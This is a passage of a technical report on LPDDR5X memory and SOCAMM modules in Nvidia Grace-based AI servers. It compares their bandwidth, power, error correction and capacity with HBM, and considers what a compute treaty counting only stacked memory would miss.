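# LPDDR5X and SOCAMM modules in data-center AI servers, and what a treaty that counts only stacked memory would miss

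## The kinds of memory in an AI server

LPDDR5X is a low-power memory that manufacturers developed for phones and laptops. The chip designer Nvidia brought it into AI servers with its Grace CPU, and it now also comes on a small replaceable server module called SOCAMM2. AI servers use it alongside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is faster, costs more, and sits beside the processors that do most of the AI arithmetic. A treaty to limit or monitor AI development could count HBM as a proxy for AI computing power. If it counted only HBM, it would miss LPDDR5X. How much that matters depends on how much LPDDR5X AI servers hold and what work it can do.

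An AI server has two kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system and prepares data. Accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, the TPU, carry out the large matrix multiplications that make up a neural network. Each kind usually has its own memory, nearly all of it dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a microscopic capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses its data when the power is off. HBM, LPDDR5X and ordinary server memory all work this way, but they differ in how many wires lead out of the memory, how fast each wire carries data and how far the signal travels.

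### From die to server

Factories make DRAM on silicon discs called wafers, each carrying many copies of the same circuit. A copy cut from the wafer is called a die. A package is a sealed component with one or more dies inside and electrical contacts on the outside. Packages go either straight onto a circuit board or onto a module, a small board that plugs into a larger one. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, tests its DRAM first on the wafer, then in packages, then on modules. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* describes a simple case, a desktop module with eight packages that each contain one 16-gigabit die. Eight bits make a byte, so the module holds 16 gigabytes (GB).

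The conventional server version of such a module is the RDIMM, which is built from DDR5 DRAM and which a technician can replace if it fails. LPDDR5X came from devices whose memory nobody expected to replace. AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) explains that manufacturers soldered it to the board and that SOCAMM2 is the industry's way of making it replaceable. AMD plans to support SOCAMM2 in a server CPU in 2027, but concedes that LPDDR5X still trails RDIMMs in error correction and in surviving the failure of a component.

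HBM cannot be replaced in the field. The assembler places the memory and the GPU side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, to form one package. SK hynix tests each finished HBM stack before that step because a bad one would waste an expensive interposer, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The accelerator and its HBM then travel as a single item, which makes them easier to count.

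### Width, speed and distance

Bandwidth is the number of bytes that a memory can deliver each second. The peak figure follows from two numbers on the data sheet:

bandwidth in GB/s = width of the interface in bits × speed per pin in gigabits per second ÷ 8

JEDEC, which sets memory standards, specifies a 2,048-bit interface for HBM4, the newest generation, at up to 8 gigabits per second per pin. That gives up to 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), from one stack. Siemens (2026) gives a range of 6.4 to 12.8 gigabits per second per pin across products, or 1.6 to 3.3 TB/s per stack.

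Micron's *Automotive LPDDR5X SDRAM*, a data sheet revised in June 2026, describes a 64-bit package that runs at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, for a total of 76.8 GB/s (64 × 9.6 ÷ 8). This part is made for cars, but the arithmetic is the same for any 64-bit package at that speed. It would take 27 such packages to match one HBM4 stack. The LPDDR5X pins are faster than the HBM4 pins, so HBM4's bandwidth advantage comes entirely from its wider interface.

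Giving LPDDR5X two thousand wires is difficult. Fast signals on many parallel lines pick up errors unless the lines are very short, as heise online's *Mobile HBM* notes, and they are short enough on an interposer but not on a circuit board. Space along the processor's edge is also limited. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemExplorer*, a design tool for AI chips, estimate that an HBM4 stack occupies about 15 mm of the processor die's edge and an LPDDR5X package about 4.1 mm. Present lithography can print a die of at most 26 by 33 mm, and designers typically reserve two edges for memory, which gives 66 mm. Ignoring the gaps between connections, that is room for four HBM4 stacks with a total of 8 TB/s, or for sixteen LPDDR5X packages with a total of 1.2 TB/s, which is less than one HBM4 stack provides.

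The "low power" in LPDDR's name can mislead, because LPDDR uses much less energy per bit than DDR5 but more than HBM. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives what it calls a ballpark comparison. An HBM4 stack draws 40 watts to deliver 1,638 GB/s. A 16 GB module of LPDDR5, the slightly slower predecessor of LPDDR5X, draws 3 watts for 51 GB/s, and a 64 GB DDR5 module draws 12 watts for the same 51 GB/s. Dividing power by bits moved gives roughly 3, 7 and 29 picojoules per bit. The comparison with DDR5 is a little generous to LPDDR, since the DDR5 module holds four times as much data; per gigabyte held, the two draw about the same power in this table. *LPDDR for General-Purpose and AI Workloads in Large-Scale Data Center Deployments* (Anjam, Yarlagadda and colleagues, July 2026), a white paper from Meta and Micron, which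 sells LPDDR5X, puts LPDDR5X at about one-third of DDR5's power.

Wu and colleagues also find that reading a bit takes more energy from LPDDR5X than from HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, at about 5 picojoules compared with about 3. *RPU* (2026), a separate chip design, cites 3.44 picojoules for HBM3E. When idle, LPDDR5X uses less power than HBM3E. Wu and colleagues give under 8 milliwatts per gigabyte for LPDDR5X and 50 to 100 for HBM3E. On those figures, LPDDR5X is well suited to holding large amounts of data that the processor seldom accesses.

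*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an energy model for AI hardware, assigns 5.0 picojoules per bit to LPDDR5X itself, close to the 4.6 it assigns to the older HBM in Nvidia's A100 GPU. It adds another 10.5 picojoules per bit when the LPDDR5X is moved away from the accelerator, behind a serial link and a switch.

| | HBM4 stack | LPDDR5X package | DDR5 RDIMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface width | 2,048 bits | 64 bits | 64 bits |
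| Speed per pin | 8 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | 6.4 Gb/s |
| Peak bandwidth | 2,048 GB/s | 76.8 GB/s | 51.2 GB/s |
| Energy per bit at full speed, from Ma and Patterson's figures | about 3 pJ | about 7 pJ (LPDDR5) | about 29 pJ |
| Position | on an interposer beside the processor | on the board near the processor, or on a module | in a socket on the board |
| Replaceable | no | only on a module | yes |

The RDIMM column describes a module that runs at 6,400 megatransfers per second, and AMD expects the next generation to pass 8,000. GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards, sits on the board around the processor and is faster than LPDDR5X but slower than HBM. In Wu and colleagues' table, one GDDR7 chip delivers 128 GB/s and uses about 5.6 picojoules per bit read.

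### Why "stacked memory" is ambiguous

HBM, often called "stacked memory", consists of up to 16 DRAM dies stacked on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Through-silicon vias, copper-filled holes that run vertically through the dies, connect them. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of these vias. In August 2026, the version with 12 DRAM dies was in production and the 16-die version was still under qualification.

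But LPDDR5X packages usually contain a stack too. The Micron part above holds four or eight dies in a package no more than 1.1 mm high. Manufacturers grind dies down to around 50 micrometres, as heise online describes, and stack them. The wiring runs around the outside of the silicon, whereas HBM's connections pass through it. In the usual method, according to SK hynix's account of its packaging, an adhesive film holds each die in place and thin wires of gold, copper or aluminium connect the dies to the base of the package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA commissions DRAM giants to develop SoCAMM*, relaying Korean press reports, describes the same method, wire bonding, in Nvidia's first server module for LPDDR5X.

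Putting more dies in a package increases its capacity but reduces its speed, because the extra dies add electrical load to the wires. Anjam and colleagues compared two otherwise similar servers. The one with more dies on each channel held 512 GB per CPU and ran at 6,400 megatransfers per second, while the other held 256 GB and ran at 8,533.

More careful wording does not fully fix the definition. "Vertical connections" could cover an SK hynix technique for LPDDR that replaces the curved wires with straight vertical ones, which still don't go through the silicon. "Through-silicon vias" would include some DDR5, since a Micron announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp compares the company's 128 GB RDIMM with rival modules whose dies have such vias. Requiring an interposer could exclude SPHBM4, a variant JEDEC has been preparing that uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but a different base die, and can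 sit on an ordinary organic substrate. From here on, HBM means the product family that JEDEC standardizes under that name, and being stacked is not enough to make memory HBM. How "stack" is read also has legal weight in US export controls.

### What AI work keeps in memory

A language model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, requires memory for the weights and some working space. Training also requires memory for activations, gradients and the optimizer state at the same time. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, and training has to keep or recompute them until it has calculated the gradients. A gradient is the correction for a weight, meaning which way and how strongly to change it. The optimizer state is a record of past gradients that steadies the next change.

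Training a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 GB for the weights and another 140 GB for the gradients. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages per weight, which take 560 GB at four bytes each. Before counting activations, the total is 840 GB, which requires 24 HBM4 stacks of 36 GB. The training program reads and writes the running averages, called the optimizer state, only once per step, while it uses the weights and activations throughout. The main difficulty with optimizer state is therefore capacity, and a slower memory can hold it if the transfers don't delay the rest of the training.

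Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight it fetches serves many tokens (words or parts of words), and arithmetic usually limits the speed. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass through the weights. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times more bytes per arithmetic operation in decode than in prefill.

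Eight HBM3E stacks deliver around 8 TB/s, so reading the 140 GB of weights in the same 70-billion-weight model takes 17.5 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most 57 tokens a second. The faster of Anjam and colleagues' two LPDDR5X servers has a peak of 512 GB/s per CPU, so the same read takes over a quarter of a second, and the limit is below four tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, run faster on both kinds of memory, but the ratio between the two speeds stays the same.

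Operators reduce this burden by batching, or serving many users together, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each. But each user needs a separate KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model can continue a text without recomputing the earlier parts. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and decode also has to read it for every token. Wu and colleagues find that it can pass 50 GB in agentic work, where a model calls tools and accumulates a long record. The cache therefore needs both capacity and bandwidth while a conversation is active, but only capacity while it is paused.

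As a rough rule, capacity limits training and bandwidth limits decode. Karfakis and colleagues tested a similar claim by simulating clusters of A100 GPUs and doubling one resource at a time. In training a 70-billion-weight Llama model, doubling memory capacity saved the most energy, 28% per token, mainly because the GPUs no longer had to recompute activations and could split the model into fewer pieces. In decode for DeepSeek-V3, doubling bandwidth saved 26%, but doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% because it allowed larger batches. None of the upgrades saved more than 6% until the software settings were changed to exploit them, so the benefit of extra memory depends on the operator's software.

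### Why a treaty might count memory

Counting HBM is attractive because few companies make it and many AI chips use it. In April 2026, Siemens listed SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as having HBM3E in production shipment. Ma and Patterson write that current datacenter GPUs and TPUs rely on HBM, so a count at those three firms would cover most of what a builder of leading AI systems needs. A Micron vice-president told Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*, that every generation of HBM adds manufacturing complexity and takes longer to produce, which should make a new or hidden supplier less likely. But the small number of suppliers isn't enough to justify counting only HBM, because AMD lists the same three firms as preparing LPDDR5X modules for servers. The stronger reason to single out HBM is that LPDDR5X also goes into phones and laptops, so a treaty that counted it would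 have to distinguish server parts from the rest.

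## Grace, Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell: LPDDR5X soldered beside the CPU

LPDDR5X reached AI servers through Grace, the first data-center CPU Nvidia designed. Nvidia (2021) announced it on April 12, 2021, as a processor for training very large AI models and for scientific computing, and named the Swiss Supercomputing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory as the first customers. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia promised memory with twice the bandwidth and ten times the energy efficiency of DDR4, the generation before DDR5. Nvidia also promised that Grace and its GPU would share a single set of memory addresses.

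Nvidia mostly sells Grace on a board with at least one other processor, and calls the combination a superchip. The GH200, or Grace Hopper, joins one Grace to one Hopper GPU. The GB200, or Grace Blackwell, announced in March 2024, joins one Grace to two Blackwell GPUs, and a rack called the GB200 NVL72 holds 36 of these superchips. The GB300 NVL72 rack also has 36 Grace CPUs, but with 72 newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Another superchip has two Grace CPUs and no GPU, so it contains no HBM. As of June 2026, two of the ten highest-ranked supercomputers used the GH200, according to *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), a study of Grace's successor that uses Grace as its baseline.

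### Why Nvidia chose a phone memory

Nvidia explained its choice of LPDDR5X in 2022 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. In *NVIDIA Grace*, Evans compared three memory options for a server CPU. All the figures are Nvidia's own, and those for power and cost are relative to LPDDR5X.

| | HBM2e, four stacks | DDR5, eight channels | LPDDR5X, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 64 GB | up to 4 TB | up to 512 GB |
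| Bandwidth | up to 1.8 TB/s | up to 358 GB/s | up to 546 GB/s |
| Power per GB/s | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Cost per GB | more than 3 | 1 | 1 |

HBM had by far the most bandwidth, but it held an eighth as much as LPDDR5X and cost more than three times as much per gigabyte. DDR5 matched LPDDR5X on cost and could hold eight times as much, but it had a third less bandwidth and needed eight times the power per GB/s. In a post on the two-CPU superchip, Nvidia adds that the power saved can go to the CPU's cores, and that the compact memory doubles the density of a design with conventional modules.

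Bandwidth mattered to Nvidia partly because the memory had to supply data to the fast link between Grace and its partner. Evans noted in the comparison that this link carries 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Eight channels of DDR5 at 358 GB/s could not fill one direction of the link, but LPDDR5X at 546 GB/s could.

Nvidia gave up capacity in exchange, and to address this Evans calculated how much memory a language model needs. By his figures, running GPT-3 at one byte per weight takes 175 GB, and training it takes over 2.5 TB. His slide compares four Grace Hopper superchips with sixteen Hopper GPUs without Grace, a fourfold reduction in the number of GPUs needed to hold the training data. Capacity alone would give a larger reduction, since reaching 2.5 TB takes 27 GPUs with 96 GB each but only five superchips if each adds 512 GB of LPDDR5X. The reduction applies only to fitting the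 model in memory, because five GPUs do far less arithmetic than 27 and would take much longer to train it.

On its current page for Grace, Nvidia claims a fivefold power advantage over DDR5, down from the earlier eightfold, and lists the memory's power as about 16 watts at 500 GB/s. Another Nvidia post gives about 15 watts. Sixteen watts at that speed is 4 picojoules per bit, well below the roughly 7 implied by Ma and Patterson's figures for LPDDR5.

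A March 2025 test in Micron's *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads* partly checks Nvidia's claims by running equal numbers of reads and writes on a GH200 and on an Intel server with DDR5. The LPDDR5X drew 19.9 watts while moving 293 GB/s, and the DDR5 drew 86.5 watts while moving 215 GB/s. The DDR5 therefore used nearly six times as much power per GB/s, a ratio between Nvidia's two claims. But the LPDDR5X result works out to 8.5 picojoules per bit, twice what Nvidia's 16 watts imply. Micron, which sells LPDDR5X, took the LPDDR5X power figure from Nvidia's power model and the DDR5 figure from the server's performance counters. The direction of the result is credible, since Ma and Patterson also found a large gap, but the exact ratio still depends on the suppliers' figures.

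### From 32 channels to 546 GB/s

Grace reads and writes its memory over 32 channels, each 16 bits wide and each with its own controller, so that it can serve 32 separate requests at once. Together the channels form an interface of 512 bits, a quarter of the width of one HBM4 stack. Moore and colleagues give the speed as 8,532 megatransfers per second, or 8.532 gigabits per second on every data wire. The peak bandwidth is then

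512 × 8.532 ÷ 8 = 546 GB/s

Grace can have 512 GB of LPDDR5X on the board, but software can use only 480. The reason is error correction, as *LPDDR5 RAS*, a technical note on the reliability of this memory, explains. Stored bits occasionally flip by accident. An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to the data, and from these the memory controller can find a flipped bit and restore it. Conventional server modules have extra chips and extra wires for the check bits. An LPDDR5X channel is always 16 bits wide and has no wires to spare, so Grace keeps the check bits in the same chips as the data. Out of every 256 bits, 240 hold data and 16 hold check bits:

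512 GB × 240 ÷ 256 = 480 GB

This method, called inline ECC, also uses bandwidth, since the check bits travel over the same wires as the data. Taking a sixteenth off 546 GB/s leaves 512 GB/s, the figure in Nvidia's GH200 datasheet (2023). Error correction therefore seems to account for the difference between the two published peaks.

Nvidia sells Grace with 120, 240 or 480 GB and lists up to 512 GB/s for the two smaller versions but only 384 GB/s for the largest. The same arithmetic explains the lower figure. The memory in the GH200 that Micron tested ran at 6,400 megatransfers per second, which gives a raw peak of 409.6 GB/s, and subtracting a sixteenth leaves 384 GB/s. The largest version is probably slower because it has more dies on each channel, as in the slower of Anjam and colleagues' two servers.

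Nvidia's specifications do not always show that choice. Its table for the GB200 superchip lists both "up to 480 GB" and "up to 512 GB/s", although no version of Grace on its CPU page offers both. Nvidia has corrected the figure for the rack. In March 2024, AMAX (2024), a server builder, listed the combined bandwidth of the rack's 36 CPUs as up to 18.4 TB/s (36 times 512 GB/s). Nvidia now lists 14 TB/s (36 times 384 GB/s, rounded).

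Inline ECC repairs single flipped bits. *LPDDR5 RAS* notes that it does not protect against the failure of a whole row of cells, and it probably does not protect against the failure of an entire chip either. Server engineers call the ability to survive a dead memory chip "chipkill". A presenter at the industry conference Future of Memory and Storage (2025) said that chipkill would require 50% extra memory for LPDDR5X, an "unacceptable cost adder". The presenter also judged the failure rate of LPDDR5X in current servers unacceptable, since those servers had no additional chips for check bits. Nvidia, by contrast, describes Grace's memory as having "server-class reliability" because it has ECC.

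AMD also rates LPDDR5X below RDIMMs on this point, and expects it to suit mainly environments whose software can tolerate hardware faults. Large AI training runs come reasonably close to this, because operators regularly save the run's state and can restart from the last copy.

### What independent tests measured

The best-documented independent measurement comes from Isambard 3, a British supercomputer with 384 nodes of two Grace CPUs each. Moore and colleagues ran STREAM triad, a standard benchmark that reads two long arrays, does a little arithmetic and writes the result to a third. One CPU with 120 GB of memory sustained 449.4 GB/s, which is 82% of the 546 GB/s peak, or 88% of the 512 GB/s left after error correction. Nvidia claims over 90% of the rated peak in its own test, and part of the gap may come from dividing by a different peak.

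*Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024), an early study of the GH200, reports a higher figure, 486 GB/s. Evans's 2022 results, which Nvidia obtained before it had a finished chip, ranged from 505 to 536 GB/s. Micron's lower figure, 293 GB/s, comes from the slower memory version and is 76% of that version's peak. Users can therefore expect three-quarters to nine-tenths of the data-sheet bandwidth, which is normal for server memory.

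Grace's bandwidth lead over conventional modules has not lasted. On the same benchmark, Moore and colleagues measured 332.1 GB/s on a recent AMD server CPU and 552.6 GB/s on an Intel one, both with conventional memory modules. Nvidia's 2022 comparison was with an eight-channel DDR5 design at 358 GB/s, and servers have since gained faster modules and more channels. The original argument for LPDDR5X has held up better on power than on bandwidth.

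### How a GPU reads memory that belongs to the CPU

Grace connects to its partner GPU through NVLink-C2C, short for chip-to-chip. According to *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), each processor in the GH200 has ten links, each link has nine data signals, and each signal carries 40 gigabits per second. That totals 3,600 gigabits per second, or 450 GB/s, in each direction. Nvidia usually quotes 900 GB/s, the sum of both directions, which a program reaches only if it sends and receives at full speed at the same time. A GPU fetching data from the CPU's memory is limited to 450 GB/s.

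Nvidia says the link uses 1.3 picojoules per bit. That is small compared with the energy needed to read LPDDR5X, and much less than the 10.5 picojoules that Karfakis and colleagues assign to a serial link and switch. Placing the memory on the same board as the GPU therefore saves most of the energy needed to reach it through a serial link and switch.

Besides speed, the link gives the GPU a way to find data. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and a page table records where each block of memory, or page, physically lies. In a conventional server, the CPU and GPU have separate page tables. According to Nvidia's description of Grace Hopper, the GPU in such a server cannot read memory that a program has reserved in the ordinary way. The programmer must either copy the data into the GPU's memory first or lock the pages in place and register them with Nvidia's software. Nvidia's GH200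 whitepaper (2023) says that locking and registering pages has a high overhead and prevents them from being moved later.

On a Grace superchip, both processors use one page table, which lies in the CPU's memory. A read by the GPU of data held in LPDDR5X then proceeds as follows:

1. A program running on the GPU requests the data at some virtual address.
2. The GPU's memory management unit translates this into a physical address. If it lacks the translation, it asks the corresponding unit on Grace, which looks it up in the shared page table.
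3. The address turns out to lie in LPDDR5X. If the GPU has no copy of the data in its cache, it sends a request over NVLink-C2C, and one of Grace's memory controllers fetches the data.
4. A block of 128 bytes comes back, and the GPU keeps a copy in its cache in case the program needs it again. The page stays where it was, in LPDDR5X.

*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) gives the block size as 64 bytes when the CPU reads the GPU's memory. The link is also cache-coherent, so if one processor changes data that the other has cached, the hardware stops the other from using the outdated value. None of this requires action by the programmer.

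When a program first uses a page of memory, the system puts it in LPDDR5X if the CPU touches it first and in HBM if the GPU does. Hardware counters then record how often each processor uses each page, and Nvidia's software can move heavily used pages closer to the processor that needs them.

### How fast the path is

Several groups have measured how quickly data moves from LPDDR5X to the GPU. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) used a GH200 with the faster 120 GB LPDDR5X configuration, and *Pie* (2024), a system for running language models partly from CPU memory, used a GH200 with 96 GB of HBM. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) tested one of the two GPUs on a GB200. The last row of the table shows a Hopper GPU in Micron's DDR5 server, where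 the connection is PCIe, the general-purpose standard for attaching devices to a CPU.

| Source | Connection | Rate at which the GPU gets data from CPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, before finished chips | NVLink-C2C, GH200 | 429 GB/s |
| *Pie* | NVLink-C2C, GH200 | 419 GB/s |
| *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* | NVLink-C2C, GH200 | over 400 GB/s |
| Micron | NVLink-C2C, GH200 | 334 GB/s |
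| Graddon and colleagues | NVLink-C2C, GB200 | 304 GB/s |
| Micron | PCIe, DDR5 server | 55 GB/s |

The two memory speeds may explain the spread in the NVLink-C2C results. With 120 or 240 GB, the memory can supply 512 GB/s, so the link's 450 GB/s is the limit. With 480 GB, the memory supplies at most 384 GB/s, which is too little to fill the link. The test methods also differ, since Graddon and colleagues ran a benchmark that mixes reads and writes, while Micron timed plain copies. Transfer size matters too. *Pie* reports that only accesses larger than 16 MB reached 95% of the available bandwidth.

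The 70-billion-weight model from earlier has 140 GB of weights. At Micron's rates, moving them from CPU memory to the GPU takes 0.4 seconds on the GH200 and 2.5 seconds over PCIe. Reading them from the GH200's own HBM at 4 TB/s takes 0.035 seconds. The GPU therefore reads LPDDR5X over NVLink-C2C about six times faster than DDR5 over PCIe, but about twelve times slower than HBM.

Access is slower in the other direction, when the CPU reads the GPU's HBM. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* measured only about 140 GB/s, less than a third of what the CPU gets from its own LPDDR5X. A shared set of addresses lets both processors reach all the memory, but a program still runs well only if its data are stored near the processor that uses them most.

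On a GB200, Graddon and colleagues measured 3,963 GB/s from the GPU's own HBM and 304 GB/s from the CPU's memory, a factor of 13. They also tested managed memory, Nvidia's scheme in which software moves pages to whichever processor accesses them. When the CPU had prepared the data and the GPU accessed them for the first time, the rate was 14.1 GB/s, because the system had to handle the pages during the access. When the program requested the move in advance, the rate was 4,606 GB/s, more than 300 times as fast.

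The most informative test for AI work is one in which the data no longer fit in HBM. Graddon and colleagues gave the GPU a data set 25% larger than its own memory, so that the excess had to spill into LPDDR5X. The rate fell from above 4,600 GB/s to 968 GB/s when the program moved data in advance, and to 1,214 GB/s when it reused data that the GPU had already accessed. A simple estimate comes close to these results. Four-fifths of the data lie in HBM at about 4,600 GB/s and one-fifth in LPDDR5X at 304 GB/s, so the average rate is

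1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 4,600 + 0.2 ÷ 304) ≈ 1,200 GB/s

In this estimate, reading the one-fifth in LPDDR5X takes almost 80% of the time. The agreement may be partly luck, since the real system also spends time evicting and reloading pages. But the estimate shows why an operator who extends HBM with LPDDR5X should use it only for data the GPU seldom needs, such as the optimizer state.

### What PCIe changes

In an ordinary AI server, several GPUs share a CPU and reach its memory over PCIe. Nvidia's whitepaper compares the GH200 with one that has four Hopper GPUs and x86 CPUs, the type Intel and AMD make. Each GPU's PCIe connection provides 128 GB/s, counting both directions, about a seventh of the 900 GB/s of the GH200's NVLink-C2C. Each GPU's share of the CPU's memory bandwidth is up to 150 GB/s, compared with up to 500 GB/s on the GH200.

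The PCIe connection is so narrow that the type of CPU memory hardly affects the GPU. It carries 64 GB/s in each direction, less than a quarter of a DDR5 server's memory bandwidth. If the manufacturer replaced the DDR5 with LPDDR5X and kept PCIe, the server would use less power, but the GPU would get its data no faster. With NVLink-C2C in place of PCIe, eight channels of DDR5 with a peak of 358 GB/s would serve the GPU nearly as well as the 480 GB version of Grace does with 384 GB/s. Most of the GPU's advantage on a Grace superchip therefore comes from the link, while LPDDR5X keeps the power use acceptable. Micron's test of a 70-billion-weight model cannot separate the effect of the link from that of the memory, and Micron credits the gains to Grace, the memory and the link together.

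Servers have long had large CPU memory, but most of it is of limited use to a GPU. The Grace superchips differ because the GPU can read this memory directly at several hundred gigabytes a second. A treaty rule written only in terms of memory types would miss that difference, whichever types it listed, so the treaty would also have to describe the GPU's access to the memory.

### Capacities from GH200 to GB300

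The capacities below come from Nvidia's whitepaper and its current specification pages. Nvidia's GB300 page lists rack totals and 288 GB of HBM3e per GPU, so the row for one Grace CPU and two GPUs is calculated from those figures.

| | HBM | HBM bandwidth | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200: 1 CPU, 1 GPU | 96 GB (HBM3) or 144 GB (HBM3e) | 4 or 4.9 TB/s | up to 480 GB | up to 500 GB/s |
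| GB200 superchip: 1 CPU, 2 GPUs | 372 GB | 16 TB/s | up to 480 GB | up to 512 GB/s |
| GB200 NVL72: 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 17 TB | 14 TB/s |
| GB300: 1 CPU, 2 GPUs (calculated) | 576 GB | 16 TB/s | about 470 GB | about 390 GB/s |
| GB300 NVL72: 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs | 20 TB | up to 576 TB/s | 17 TB | 14 TB/s |

Rounding accounts for some small mismatches. Seventy-two GPUs with 288 GB each have 20.7 TB in total, which Nvidia gives as 20 TB. The 470 GB figure is probably the usual 480 GB, since 36 times 480 GB is 17.3 TB. Supermicro (2025), which builds GB200 servers, lists the same 372 GB of HBM3e and up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X for each superchip. Its compute tray, the drawer that slides into the rack, holds two superchips, with up to 960 GB of LPDDR5X between them.

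A rule that counts memory in gigabytes would also have to define the gigabyte. Nvidia's data sheet lists 372 GB for a GB200 superchip, or 186 GB per GPU. Graddon and colleagues found 189,471 mebibytes available on one GPU, which is 185 GB if a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes, but 199 GB if it means a billion bytes. The data sheet evidently uses the binary gigabyte. The two definitions differ by 7%, enough to matter in a declaration that covers thousands of GPUs.

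Across these generations, Nvidia has increased the HBM for each GPU from 96 GB to 288 GB. The LPDDR5X for each GPU has halved, from 480 GB to about 240 GB, because two GPUs now share one Grace. LPDDR5X has also become slower relative to HBM. In the whitepaper, Nvidia advertised that the GH200's CPU memory had 12.5% of the bandwidth of its GPU memory, compared with 5% in the x86 server. In the GB200 and GB300 racks, the figure is 2.4%, with 14 TB/s for LPDDR5X and 576 TB/s for HBM.

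A GPU can also use the LPDDR5X of other superchips, a feature Nvidia calls Extended GPU Memory. The request travels over NVLink, the network between GPUs, to a GPU on the other superchip, and from there over NVLink-C2C to that superchip's LPDDR5X. Nvidia's whitepaper gives a speed of 450 GB/s and describes a system of 256 GH200 superchips in which every GPU can address all 144 TB of memory, HBM and LPDDR5X together. Nvidia also adds the two types together in its marketing, which lists up to 624 GB of "fast-access memory" for the GH200 and 37 TB of "fast memory" for the GB300 rack. LPDDR5X makes up more than half of the GH200 total and nearly half of the GB300 total.

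### What soldering costs the operator

Nvidia solders Grace's memory to the board that carries the processors, so the operator has to choose a capacity at the time of purchase. A technician can add modules to a DDR5 server when a new model needs more memory, but the owner of a GH200 with 120 GB who later wants 480 GB has to buy another superchip, including a GPU they may not need. Buyers who choose 480 GB at the start get a quarter less LPDDR5X bandwidth, and they can't reverse that choice either.

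Repairs are the larger problem. A technician in a data center can swap a failed RDIMM but not a soldered package, so the operator has to replace the whole board. On a GB200, that board carries a Grace CPU, two Blackwell GPUs and 372 GB of HBM3E, all of which may still work. The tray also holds a second superchip, so work on it is likely to take four GPUs out of service. AMD also says that soldering limits upgrades and complicates maintenance, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it has plans for SOCAMM2. Grace's limited error correction makes repairs harder to schedule, since a server without chipkill is less likely to keep running until a convenient time.

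Soldered memory is easier for an inspector to account for, because an owner cannot easily add to it or move it to another machine, and Nvidia lists only three sizes for Grace. An inspector who had already counted GH200 or GB200 superchips by their HBM could look up the maximum LPDDR5X that came with them. Replaceable modules would make that limit unreliable, and Nvidia seems to have considered them for the GB300. An early specification reproduced in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 18 TB of "SOCAMM with LPDDR5X", and ServeTheHome connected Micron's SOCAMM modules with GB300 servers in March 2025. Nvidia's current page, however, lists 17 TB of LPDDR5X and does not mention modules.

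## SOCAMM and SOCAMM2: from Nvidia's own module to a JEDEC standard

The method of attaching LPDDR5X to a board without solder comes from laptops. In 2022, Dell introduced the Compression Attached Memory Module (CAMM) in the Precision 7670, a workstation laptop. TechSpot credits the design to Tom Schnell and notes that it was thinner than earlier laptop memory and sat closer to the CPU. The shorter distance suits LPDDR5X, which needs short signal lines.

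JEDEC turned Dell's CAMM into an industry standard called CAMM2, with Schnell as chairman of the task group. JEDEC's *Compression Attached Memory Module (CAMM2) Common Standard* (JESD318, November 2023) defines one version for DDR5 and another for LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X. The two versions share a connector design, but their contacts carry different signals, and JEDEC made the mountings different so that a module can't be fitted to a board made for the other version. A manufacturer can also split the connector lengthwise to hold two DDR5 modules at different heights, 2.85 mm and 7.5 mm.

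JEDEC announced CAMM2 in December 2023 and expected the LPDDR version to go mainly into notebooks, though it also mentioned "certain server market segments". Nvidia nevertheless developed a separate module for servers, SOCAMM ("SO" stands for small outline). The likely reason is that several narrow modules can lie side by side next to a processor. Micron's first SOCAMM measured 14 by 90 mm, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's homegrown memory design is almost standardized and ready for everyone*. The same article, which appears to republish one from Tom's Hardware, gives the module's top speed as 8,533 megatransfers per second. The memory soldered beside the faster versions of Grace runs at the same speed.

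### Why SOCAMM gave way to SOCAMM2

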